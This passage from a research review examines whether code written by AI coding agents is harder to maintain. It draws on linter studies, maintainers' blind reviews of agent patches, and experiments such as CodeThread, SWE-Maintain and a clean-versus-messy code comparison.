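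They compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file, using difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters over the same months, which removes trends that affect both groups. They measured quality with SonarQube, a static analysis tool.

| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
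| Lines added | +28.6% |
| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed higher.

Both measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise as a project grows. He and colleagues fitted a second model that accounted more fully for changes in size. In that model, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The 9% is a better guide to how the code itself differed, because most of the 41.6% probably reflects growth.

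This result is relevant to linters because SonarQube's warnings include maintainability rules. For their size and activity, the adopters had no more warnings than other projects, yet their code was more complex. But the projects did have warnings, so this isn't evidence about code that has no warnings.

A configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much of the code it wrote. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the file made at least 80% of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused the increases. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to the usual practice of the time. Current agents may have a different effect.

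### Linter findings in merged commits

Most commits by AI coding tools introduce no new linter findings. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits that Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin wrote or co-wrote in 6,299 repositories. Before and after each commit, they ran Pylint on Python files, ESLint on JavaScript and TypeScript files, and the security scanner Semgrep on all of these files.

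About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Those commits introduced an average of 17.5 issues each, or 484,366 in total. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the issues by hand and found that about 86% were real.

The other 91%, roughly 275,000 commits, passed these tools without a new finding. They would be a good place to look for poor structure that the tools missed, but Liu and colleagues did not examine architecture. Their method would also miss some structural findings, because it counted an issue only if it was on a line the commit had changed. Linters usually report an overly complex function on its first line, so the method would not count the issue if a commit made an existing function too complex by adding branches in the middle.

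Maintainability problems made up 89.3% of the issues. They also dominated the SonarQube findings in agents' merged bug fixes, according to *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026). The five most common in the larger study were:

- error handlers that catch every kind of error (41,374)
- unused variables or parameters in JavaScript and TypeScript (28,272)
- unused arguments in Python (24,357)
- variables that hide another variable of the same name (20,647)
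- code that uses the internal parts of another class (19,796)

Only the last of these is mainly about how parts of a program depend on each other.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the repository. The share was almost the same, 22.8%, for issues more than nine months old. Many of the issues that were no longer present had disappeared quickly. In Stirling-PDF, for example, a commit by Claude left an unused variable, and a maintainer removed it the next day in a commit called "Fix TypeScript linting error".

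The study has no human comparison group, because people may use AI without leaving a trace, so it doesn't show that AI tools introduce more issues than people do. The tools removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Mao and colleagues compared AI-labelled code with human code using GitHub's analysis tool CodeQL, which produced 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-labelled code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of human code.

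### Which reported problems a linter could catch

Developers also report many problems that no linter would find. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, sorted such reports into 87 types. The reports came from 230 commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, 453 exchanges in which a developer or ChatGPT pointed out a mistake in ChatGPT's code, and interviews with 20 people who program with AI.

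The taxonomy does not record which problems a tool could detect, but in most cases this follows from how linters and type checkers work:

| Problem | Reports | Could a linter or type checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names that do not resolve, such as calls to functions that do not exist | 94 | Usually |
| Syntax and type errors | 87 | Yes |
| Unsuitable algorithm | 71 | No |
| Missing or partial features | 50 | No |
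| Unhandled special cases | 44 | Sometimes, for example if a value may be missing |
| Wrong function or library feature used | 36 | Only if it does not fit the surrounding code |
| Wrong parameters | 32 | If the number or type is wrong, but not if only the value is |
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 26 | Exact copies and unused code, but rarely a rewritten version |

An agent that runs a compiler or type checker can find most problems of the first two kinds itself, so they should be less common in its code than in these reports, many of which come from chat sessions. The same tools would do little about the other problems.

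Some of the duplication was easy to detect, such as a class that Copilot defined twice in one file. In another case, the model wrote a new version of a component that the project already had, and the developer had to tell it to reuse the original. Other maintainability problems in the taxonomy include needlessly complex solutions and drift from the original architecture. A linter could catch some of that drift, but only if the project had added rules for it.

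In one conversation, a developer asked ChatGPT to refactor some code, and it shortened a long parameter list but produced an overly long function. A linter with limits on parameter count and function length would have reported the long function. The reverse happened in the CodeScene experiment when agents split functions.

The counts reflect what developers noticed and recorded, not how often each problem occurs. For instance, unsuitable algorithms appeared in 54 exchanges but only 7 commits, probably because developers seldom commit code that is obviously wrong. Maintainability made up 11.8% of the reports, but 19 of the 20 interviewees mentioned it. Many interviewees said they used linters, type checkers or automated tests, so those tools had apparently not solved the problem.

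### Suppressions by people and agents

People often silence static analysis findings. A 2025 study presented at the software engineering conference FSE found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects, an average of 160 per project. *Quieting the Static* (2023) describes developers silencing warnings they could not act on, including some in test code, where a rule's assumptions may not hold.

The rate of suppressions by agents is unknown because no comparable count exists. A total per project would not be enough to compare agents with people, since it depends on the project's size and its active rules. A fair comparison would count the suppressions each author added per 1,000 lines under the same rules and check how many were justified.

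The missing count also affects the persistence figures. Liu and colleagues do not mention restoring suppressed findings, so if someone suppressed an issue after an AI tool introduced it, the study would probably have recorded it as resolved.

### Tasks, authorship and earlier checks

Agents and people often do different work, so comparing their code can unfairly favor either group. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mainly give agents repetitive, well-structured tasks. If those tasks need simpler code, agents' code will look simpler than people's even if agents would do worse on the same task.

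Projects also accept agents' changes more often for some types of task than for others. According to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), projects merged 84.0% of agents' pull requests for routine chores but only 55.4% of those meant to improve performance. Researchers can measure reverts and later edits only for merged changes. In Kraishan's sample, projects merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests and 76% of people's, so reviewers may have filtered out more of Copilot's weaker work.

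Authorship is uncertain in both the human and agent groups. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) treats a pull request as human if no agent left a detectable trace, but developers can easily use agents without leaving one, which makes the two groups look more alike. The agents that do leave traces may also be unrepresentative. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that sets up servers and networks, disclosed agents created new infrastructure more often than people did, but the type of work did not differ reliably between people and "silent" agents.

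In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 6,819 accepted agent pull requests and found that developers had edited about 24% of them before accepting them, often to refactor the code. Some of the code that researchers measure as an agent's work therefore owes its structure partly to a person.

Establishing which checks ran before a commit is even harder. Many projects run automatic checks, which may include a linter, on every pull request. Cynthia and colleagues found that no automatic checks had run on 11.2% of the agent pull requests accepted by a project's main developers and 19.1% of those accepted by less active contributors. Some projects also merge changes that failed a check.

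Even when every check passed, the repository usually doesn't show what the agent ran during its session, what problems the tools reported or how the agent cleared them. A study could partly get around this by running each project's own linter on the merged code and then measuring the structure of the code that passed, but none of these studies did so.

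## What maintainers and experienced programmers find when they read the code

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reject many agent-written changes that pass the tests, often because of poor code quality. Experienced programmers find faults that ordinary linter rules don't cover, such as new code that duplicates an existing function. But reviewers' standards vary, so one person's verdict on one change is weak evidence.

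### METR's blind review

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches (sets of changes) as if deciding whether to merge them. Two maintained scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. Five models had written the patches while attempting 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for unfair tests.

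Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The main results count every patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from. It also included 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, though a maintainer might have recognised some of these. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 patches.

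METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for the human patches, to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score was 50%. The human patches score 100% on this scale.

After adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores. Before adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two gaps imply the following averages:

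| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainer accepted the patch | 23% |
| Maintainer accepted the patch, adjusted | 33% |

Maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR's summary says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing AI patches even after adjusting for the human acceptance rate, but these averages give an adjusted rejection rate nearer to four in ten.

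The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they reject human patches that were good enough to merge. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 30 points.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect that person's standards.

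### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. A patch could fail to fix the problem properly, break other code, or have poor code quality, which meant that it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons differed between models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its patch passed without properly fixing the problem.
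- Claude 4 Opus had few more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet. However, many more of its failures were due only to code quality, where the earlier model had failed the tests.
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on 4 Opus in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

A software executive pointed out in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that breaking other code was rarely the reason.

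These results show that maintainers reject working code because of its quality, but not how much of that code would have passed a linter. The maintainers had no linter or test results because the projects' automatic checks could not run on the old versions of the code that METR used. Those checks would normally report many formatting and style faults before a maintainer read the patch, so the "code quality" category mixes faults that a linter would catch with faults it would miss.

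The category also leaves out some structural problems. If a badly organised patch had a bug, the maintainer could give the bug as the main reason. The tasks also left little room for poor structure, since the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average.

### An earlier study that counted linter faults separately

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was smaller but separated linter faults from other quality problems. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and was told to run any linting steps it found there. The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

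Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Three of these had linting, formatting or typing faults, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, so at most one could have had other quality problems without linter faults. This sample is too small to estimate how often code with a clean linter report is poorly structured, and results from an agent that leaves linter faults are weak evidence about one that fixes them.

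One of the four patches shows what a linter would miss. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece of text by its visible characters, since a single emoji can take up several units of storage. The project already had a function for counting visible characters, and the maintainer's solution used it:

```js
numClusters = numGraphemeClusters( str );
```

The agent wrote a new function, `findAllBreaks`, and worked out the count from its result:

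```js
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );
count = breaks.length + 1;
```

A few lines later, the agent's code checks whether `count` is zero, but `count` can't be zero because it is a length plus one. The patch passed all 26 tests. It had linter faults, but fixing them would not have led the agent to the existing function. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the patch mergeable.

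### Adding GitLab support to CCMenu

Doernenburg (2026) gives a more detailed example in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*. He used agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a project's automatic builds have succeeded. CCMenu already supported GitHub, a similar service. He first tried Windsurf with Claude Sonnet 3.5, and later Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

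One fault concerned the access token, a piece of text that lets the application see private projects. Public projects do not need one. In Swift, the language of CCMenu, `String?` means text or nothing, while `String` means that there must be text. The existing GitHub functions used `String?` wherever the token was optional, but the agent's GitLab functions required a token:

```swift
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String) -> URLRequest
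```

This compiled at first. In the next step, the agent wrote code that called the function with an optional token, and the compiler reported a type error. Doernenburg pasted the error into Windsurf, which changed the call so that it passed empty text when there was no token:

```swift
GitLabAPI.requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")
```

The agent's repair removed the compiler error, and the code worked. But a missing token could now be represented as either nothing or empty text, and every call to the function needed the same workaround. The better repair was to add one question mark to the function, making the token's type `String?`. The compiler accepts both repairs, so a reader can't tell from a clean compile which one the agent chose.

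Doernenburg found several other faults. He does not mention running a linter, but how such tools work suggests what they would have reported:

| What the agent did or proposed | Would a tool report it? |
|---|---|
| Used empty text to mean "no token" | Probably not, because this is valid Swift |
| Wanted to add an unnecessary cache | No, because a tool cannot tell whether the application needs one |
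| Wrote complicated logic for an overlap between users and organisations that exists in GitHub but not in GitLab | No, because finding the fault requires knowledge of GitLab |
| Rebuilt web addresses in several places instead of calling existing functions | A clone detector might, if the copies were similar enough |
| Left out an option to change the base address for testing in some of those copies | No, unless a test used that option |

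Finding these faults required knowing what the token meant, how GitLab works and what the rest of the application already did. A team could add rules against some of them, but only after someone had noticed the fault.

Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote, and he knew that an agent had written the code. He also found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code that needed less rework. The code was still not high quality, but the improvement was enough for him to start using the tool regularly.

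### Evidence on newer models

The newest model METR tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results may not apply to current agents. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review.

Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with newer models. The nearest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and criteria for merging code for their own projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Tests, commands and a language-model judge apply those criteria automatically. Unlike METR's 2026 study, the benchmark has separate criteria for linter and style checks and for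 code quality.

In one C++ task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

The user sees the same message they would see if both lines had gone through `LOG_WARNING`. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, the message will be split between two places. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the change. A general linter rule would probably not catch it, because both lines are valid and the fault depends on the purpose of `LOG_WARNING`.

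Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria, and a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Current models therefore still often fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks. But the overall score combines behaviour, testing and code quality, so it does not show how often structure was the problem.

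### How much reviewers' judgements vary

METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, but most of those patches were close to acceptable. The maintainers rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%, so some of the disagreement was about small details.

METR also used these ratings to apply a less strict test, counting every patch rated above 80% as a success. The unadjusted average gap between test scores and maintainers' judgements then fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Small details may explain part of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

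Reviewers also judge code differently when they know that an AI wrote it. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. The difference was largest for refactoring, where 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. The effect was no smaller among more experienced reviewers. The survey measured stated willingness, not actual reviews, but it suggests that hiding who wrote the code is especially important when people judge changes to structure.

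Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in repositories without agent activity. A project might therefore accept a change now that it would have rejected earlier.

Decisions in real projects are even harder to interpret, because maintainers often reject changes for reasons unrelated to the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers left no comment when closing most of the pull requests they had marked as AI slop, and closed some only because the requests looked AI-generated.

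Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 decisions on agents' pull requests. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% resulted from the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason. So it would be wrong to blame the code for at least 31% of the rejections, and perhaps for as many as 64%.

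## Whether poor structure makes later changes harder

Coding agents fail more often at a later task when they build on agent-written code than on human-written code. The evidence points more to how the earlier code behaves than to how it is organised. In the only experiment that changed the quality of the code while keeping its behaviour the same, the agent succeeded about equally often on both versions but used slightly fewer tokens on the cleaner one.

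### The same task on human code and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, turned ordinary benchmark tasks into pairs of dependent tasks. Their method, CodeThread, has three steps:

1. Take a benchmark task, which consists of a project, a request such as a bug report, and tests. Delete the bodies of the functions the request concerns, but keep their names and parameters.
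2. Have an agent write the missing bodies from a description. Keep its version only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the bug report.
3. Give the bug report to the same agent twice, once with the original human functions in place and once with the agent-written ones. Score both attempts with the same tests.

Both starting points pass the same existing tests, so any consistent difference in success should come from who wrote the functions.

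The experiment began with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For the two models that attempted all of them, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, only about half of the tasks remained after step 2. The table covers the 406 tasks on which all four models can be compared. It shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent started from agent-written functions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
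|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents succeeded less often on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The differences on the two small benchmarks mean little, because each amounts to only one or two tasks. In the full results, which include tasks that not every model could attempt, agents succeeded 1,362 times on human code and 1,231 times on agent code, out of about 2,560 pairs, a gap of about 5 points. The gap varied a lot by model. GLM had 62 fewer successes on agent code, but GPT-5 had only 5 fewer.

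Each agent made only one attempt per starting point, so some of the individual differences are due to chance. But chance alone should favour both starting points equally, and in the 454 pairs where only one attempt succeeded, 64% of the successful attempts started from human code.

### Which differences predicted failure

Patel and colleagues then tested whether differences between the agent-written and human functions predicted which attempt would succeed. They compared cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and two measures of size, and none of the differences was a significant predictor.

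A better predictor was whether the agent's functions handled invalid input or errors differently. In the online shop, the original function might add up the parcels' weights like this:

```python
def total_weight(parcels):
    return sum(parcel.weight for parcel in parcels)
```

An agent that has to rewrite the function might produce this:

```python
def total_weight(parcels):
    return sum(getattr(parcel, "weight", 0) for parcel in parcels)
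```

If a parcel has no recorded weight, the original function stops with an error, while the agent's version counts the parcel as weighing nothing. Both pass the tests if every parcel in the tests has a weight. The two functions are also equally complex, and a typical linter would accept both. If a later task is to show the customer a message when a weight is missing, an agent could do this by catching the original function's error, but the agent's version doesn't raise one.

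When the agent's functions differed from the human ones in this way, the odds that the human version led to the only success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). Larger edits in the later task were also associated with failure on agent code, but they may be a result of the difficulty rather than its cause.

This explains only part of the gap. A language-model judge examined 262 failures on agent code where the agent's functions differed from the human ones in more than style, and attributed 54 (21%) to that difference. Patel and colleagues did not identify what caused the rest.

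The experiment is also a weak test of structure. The agents filled in functions whose names, parameters and locations people had already chosen, so they had few chances to duplicate logic or add dependencies between modules. The complexity estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. An abstract on the same experiment, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), reports larger increases in complexity and verbosity with agent-written code. So the code may well have become more complex, even though complexity did not predict which tasks failed.

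### Agents building on their own changes

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom over how to organise their changes. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes the three changes in order, building on its own work. It also attempts the second and third changes starting from the project developers' code at that point, with the same task and hidden tests.

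Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier changes (interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

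The gap grew to 14.0 points under a stricter standard, which also required the tests from all earlier changes to pass. Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by the state of the code that the agent had left for itself:

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | New task and all earlier tests, developers' code | New task and all earlier tests, agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
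|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The agents did worse mainly when their earlier work was already faulty. Part of the 21.9-point gap comes from the scoring, because an attempt that starts with a failing test fails unless the agent repairs the old fault, and the agents could not see the tests. But agents that started from faulty work also did worse on the new task itself.

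For example, in the python-unidiff project, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. It split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task needed similar logic, so the agent copied its own faulty version and failed again. It solved that second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

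The disadvantage disappeared in cases where the agent's code passed all earlier tests and the next task was not already solved. By the stricter standard, the difference was +2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1), which rules out a loss of more than half a point. On the new task alone, the interval was −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest loss is still possible.

Inherited faults also matter in larger tasks with newer models. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on tasks that each extended one feature over 2 to 10 stages, with a typical stage requiring about 400 lines of code. Agents got a stage's new behaviour working 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed its tests and 22.6% of the time when it had failed. Harder features probably explain some of that difference, and nobody ran the same stages from the developers' code to check how much. But 72.9% of the failed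 later stages contained a defect from an earlier one, and the agents almost never noticed such defects. The agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of the features.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain agree that agents do about 5 points worse on agent-written code overall. They disagree about code that passes its tests. CodeThread used only such code and still found a gap of about 5 points, whereas the SWE-Maintain result for such code rules out a loss that large by the stricter standard. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

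- **Overlap between tasks.** In CodeThread, the later task always concerns the functions that the agent wrote. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks do not depend on the earlier changes at all, so a weakness in the agent's code may never matter.
- **Size.** Half of the SWE-Maintain projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the developers' typical change was 17 lines in one file. SWE-bench includes much larger projects, such as the astronomy library Astropy, where more code may depend on the details of one function.
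- **Models.** The experiments used different models, and GPT-5 showed almost no overall gap in CodeThread either.
- **Which agent code remained.** CodeThread discarded an agent's version if it already passed any of the tests for the later bug report. Some of those versions may have been better than the human code, because the agent had avoided the bug. Discarding them could make agent code look worse.

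The length of the sequences is not a likely explanation, because SWE-Maintain has the longer sequences and found no cost.

The SWE-Maintain split is also selective. Only a third of the pairs had agent code that passed every earlier test, and the higher success rates on the developers' code show that these were easier tasks. Comparing both starting points on the same tasks removes the difference in difficulty, but the comparison may still have left out much of the worst-structured code, because an agent that understood a project well enough to pass the tests may also have organised its code better.

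One SWE-Maintain case shows that code can pass its tests and still cause failures in later tasks. An agent had to make a scheduling library, parse_crontab, work with Python 3, which had dropped some names that the library used. The developers defined replacements once, at the top of the file. The agent instead edited the individual lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code that relied on the shared definitions. The agent's version did not define those names, and 8 of 10 tests failed.

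This structural fault causes a real problem, although the test setup probably exaggerated it. Developers who had the shared definitions wrote the newer code. In an ordinary project, anyone adding that code to the agent's version would have seen the error the first time it ran, and a linter that reports undefined names would have flagged it.

The two results are compatible if tests miss some differences in behaviour, and if the harm from those differences depends on how directly the next task uses the code. This is plausible, but nobody has run both designs on the same projects.

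Both experiments compared code by who wrote it, not by how well it was structured, and agent-written code is sometimes the better organised of the two. Pan and colleagues checked whether six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its complexity and the number of other parts of the program it affected, predicted failure. None did, but the analysis included only 36 failures, so it could have missed even a large effect. On tasks that the agent had failed when starting from the developers' code, simpler earlier changes were associated with more successes. This is only weak evidence that simpler code helps, because the analysis produced 24 estimates and this association could be due to chance.

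### Clean and messy versions of the same project

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested the effect of code quality more directly. They made two versions of each of six Java and Python projects, with the same behaviour but different numbers of SonarQube findings. To create the second version, an agent fixed the findings in three messy projects and made three clean ones worse, for example by duplicating logic, adding unused code and merging small functions into large ones.

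Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs. The task descriptions did not name any files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. The table shows how results on the cleaner version differed from those on the messier one.

| Tasks | Number | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
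|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one complex function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Simple tasks in code that was the same in both versions | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The agent passed about 91% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92% on the messier code, so clean code did not help it succeed. Success rates this high left little room for improvement, and harder tasks might show a difference. The agent did read less and go back to its own edits less often on the cleaner code, though the 75% figure for the simple tasks comes from just three extra readings in one task.

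The saving was not consistent. Leaving out the simple tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11. Two cases suggest that it depends on how the clean version divides the code:

- In commons-bcel, a library for compiled Java programs, the messy version had two functions of several hundred lines that handled every kind of instruction. The clean version split each into about ten named functions. The agent could search for the one it needed, and used 35% fewer input tokens.
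- In genie, a system for running jobs on clusters of computers, the clean version added helper functions around the main logic but left that logic as it was. The agent had more code to look through and used 8% more input tokens.

Critics of the study object that an agent made the clean versions of three projects, so these may not resemble code that a careful team would write. The measurements partly support this objection. These clean versions had 73% to 88% fewer analyser findings per line, but their cognitive complexity per line was only 5% to 9% lower. The agent mostly fixed small problems and left some of the largest functions unchanged. These pairs are therefore better evidence of the value of clearing an analyser's findings than of the value of good structure.

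The objection does not apply to the other three projects, whose clean versions were private code from SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube. But an agent produced their messy versions by working through a list of SonarQube rules, so they may not resemble code that deteriorated naturally. Working on the clean version took 13.5% fewer output tokens in one project and no fewer in the other two. The clean versions of those two had many more comments than the messy ones. After Trivedi and Schmitt made the comments similar, the clean versions took fewer input tokens than the messy ones, though partly because the clean files were now shorter.

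Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which would benefit from evidence that clean code makes agents more successful, so their finding that clean code made no difference to success is more credible.

### Does structure matter to agents?

Some of this evidence suggests that structure matters less when agents maintain the code. Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every change, and say that protecting later work does not require reviewing agents' code for structural drift. Monperrus argues, without testing the claim, that an agent can read the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function it touches, while a human reviewer sees only the changed lines. If so, code that is easy for people to understand may be less valuable to an agent. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, complexity feedback did not detectably improve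 correctness, even where it removed nearly all the erosion.

Stronger models may also cope better with poor code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs. Five medium-sized models broke programs more often when the Code Health score was below 9, by 9 to 15 percentage points. The difference was under 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 point for Claude Code with the same model. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these two attempted only 1,000 programs, so the study could have missed a small effect. Claude Code also made less risky changes. In most cases it changed names or layout and left the Code Health score unchanged.

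Hagatulah and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which guided refactoring often broke code in poor condition. They suggest that people or more cautious tools should improve the worst files before an agent refactors them on its own.

The opposing view is that these experiments are too small and too short to show how much good structure helps. Good structure lets a programmer change one part of a system without reading the rest. An agent can read a 1,750-line program from start to finish, so it gains little from this. The problems caused by duplication and coupling also tend to appear after many changes, but CodeThread has two steps and SWE-Maintain three. Trivedi and Schmitt tested one change at a time and say it is unknown whether the small savings would add up over a year of work.

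Some results fit this view. In the clean-code experiment, the largest savings came from tasks that spanned several modules. In SWE-Maintain, the disadvantage on the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, but that growth includes inherited test failures, so it is not evidence about structure. Project size alone was also not enough to make structure affect the success rate in the clean-code experiment. Its projects had about 26,000 to 137,000 lines, and the agent succeeded equally often on both versions.

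So far, code structure has affected capable agents' costs more clearly than their success rates. The clean-code experiment found this, as did SlopCodeBench, where more eroded code was associated with a more expensive next stage but hardly at all with failure. Whether poor structure eventually makes agents fail more often is an open question. Answering it would require testing agents on long series of changes to large projects that start with the same behaviour but different structure.

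### When people make the later changes

In all the experiments above, an agent made the later change, but *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied people. In late 2024, 76 developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI assistants and 37 without. Then 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. Nearly all participants in both phases were professionals.

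The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its uncertainty interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The final Code Health scores were almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44. The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code is harder for people to extend, but it can't rule out a considerable effect in either direction.

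The kinds of structural problem differed between the groups. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for those who extended code written without AI. The second group more often introduced functions that pass around many basic values, such as numbers and text, because the original programmers had tended to split the code into smaller functions. Neither pattern measurably affected how long the work took.

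This is the best evidence available on human maintainers, but it is weak evidence about current coding agents. The assistants were mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and no participant handed the whole task to an agent. People chose which AI output to keep, and one described having to constantly remind the AI to follow current best practice. In the second phase, each developer made only one change, typically adding fewer than 100 lines. Two thirds of the developers assigned to that phase never submitted a valid solution, so the results may leave out those who found the code hardest to work with.

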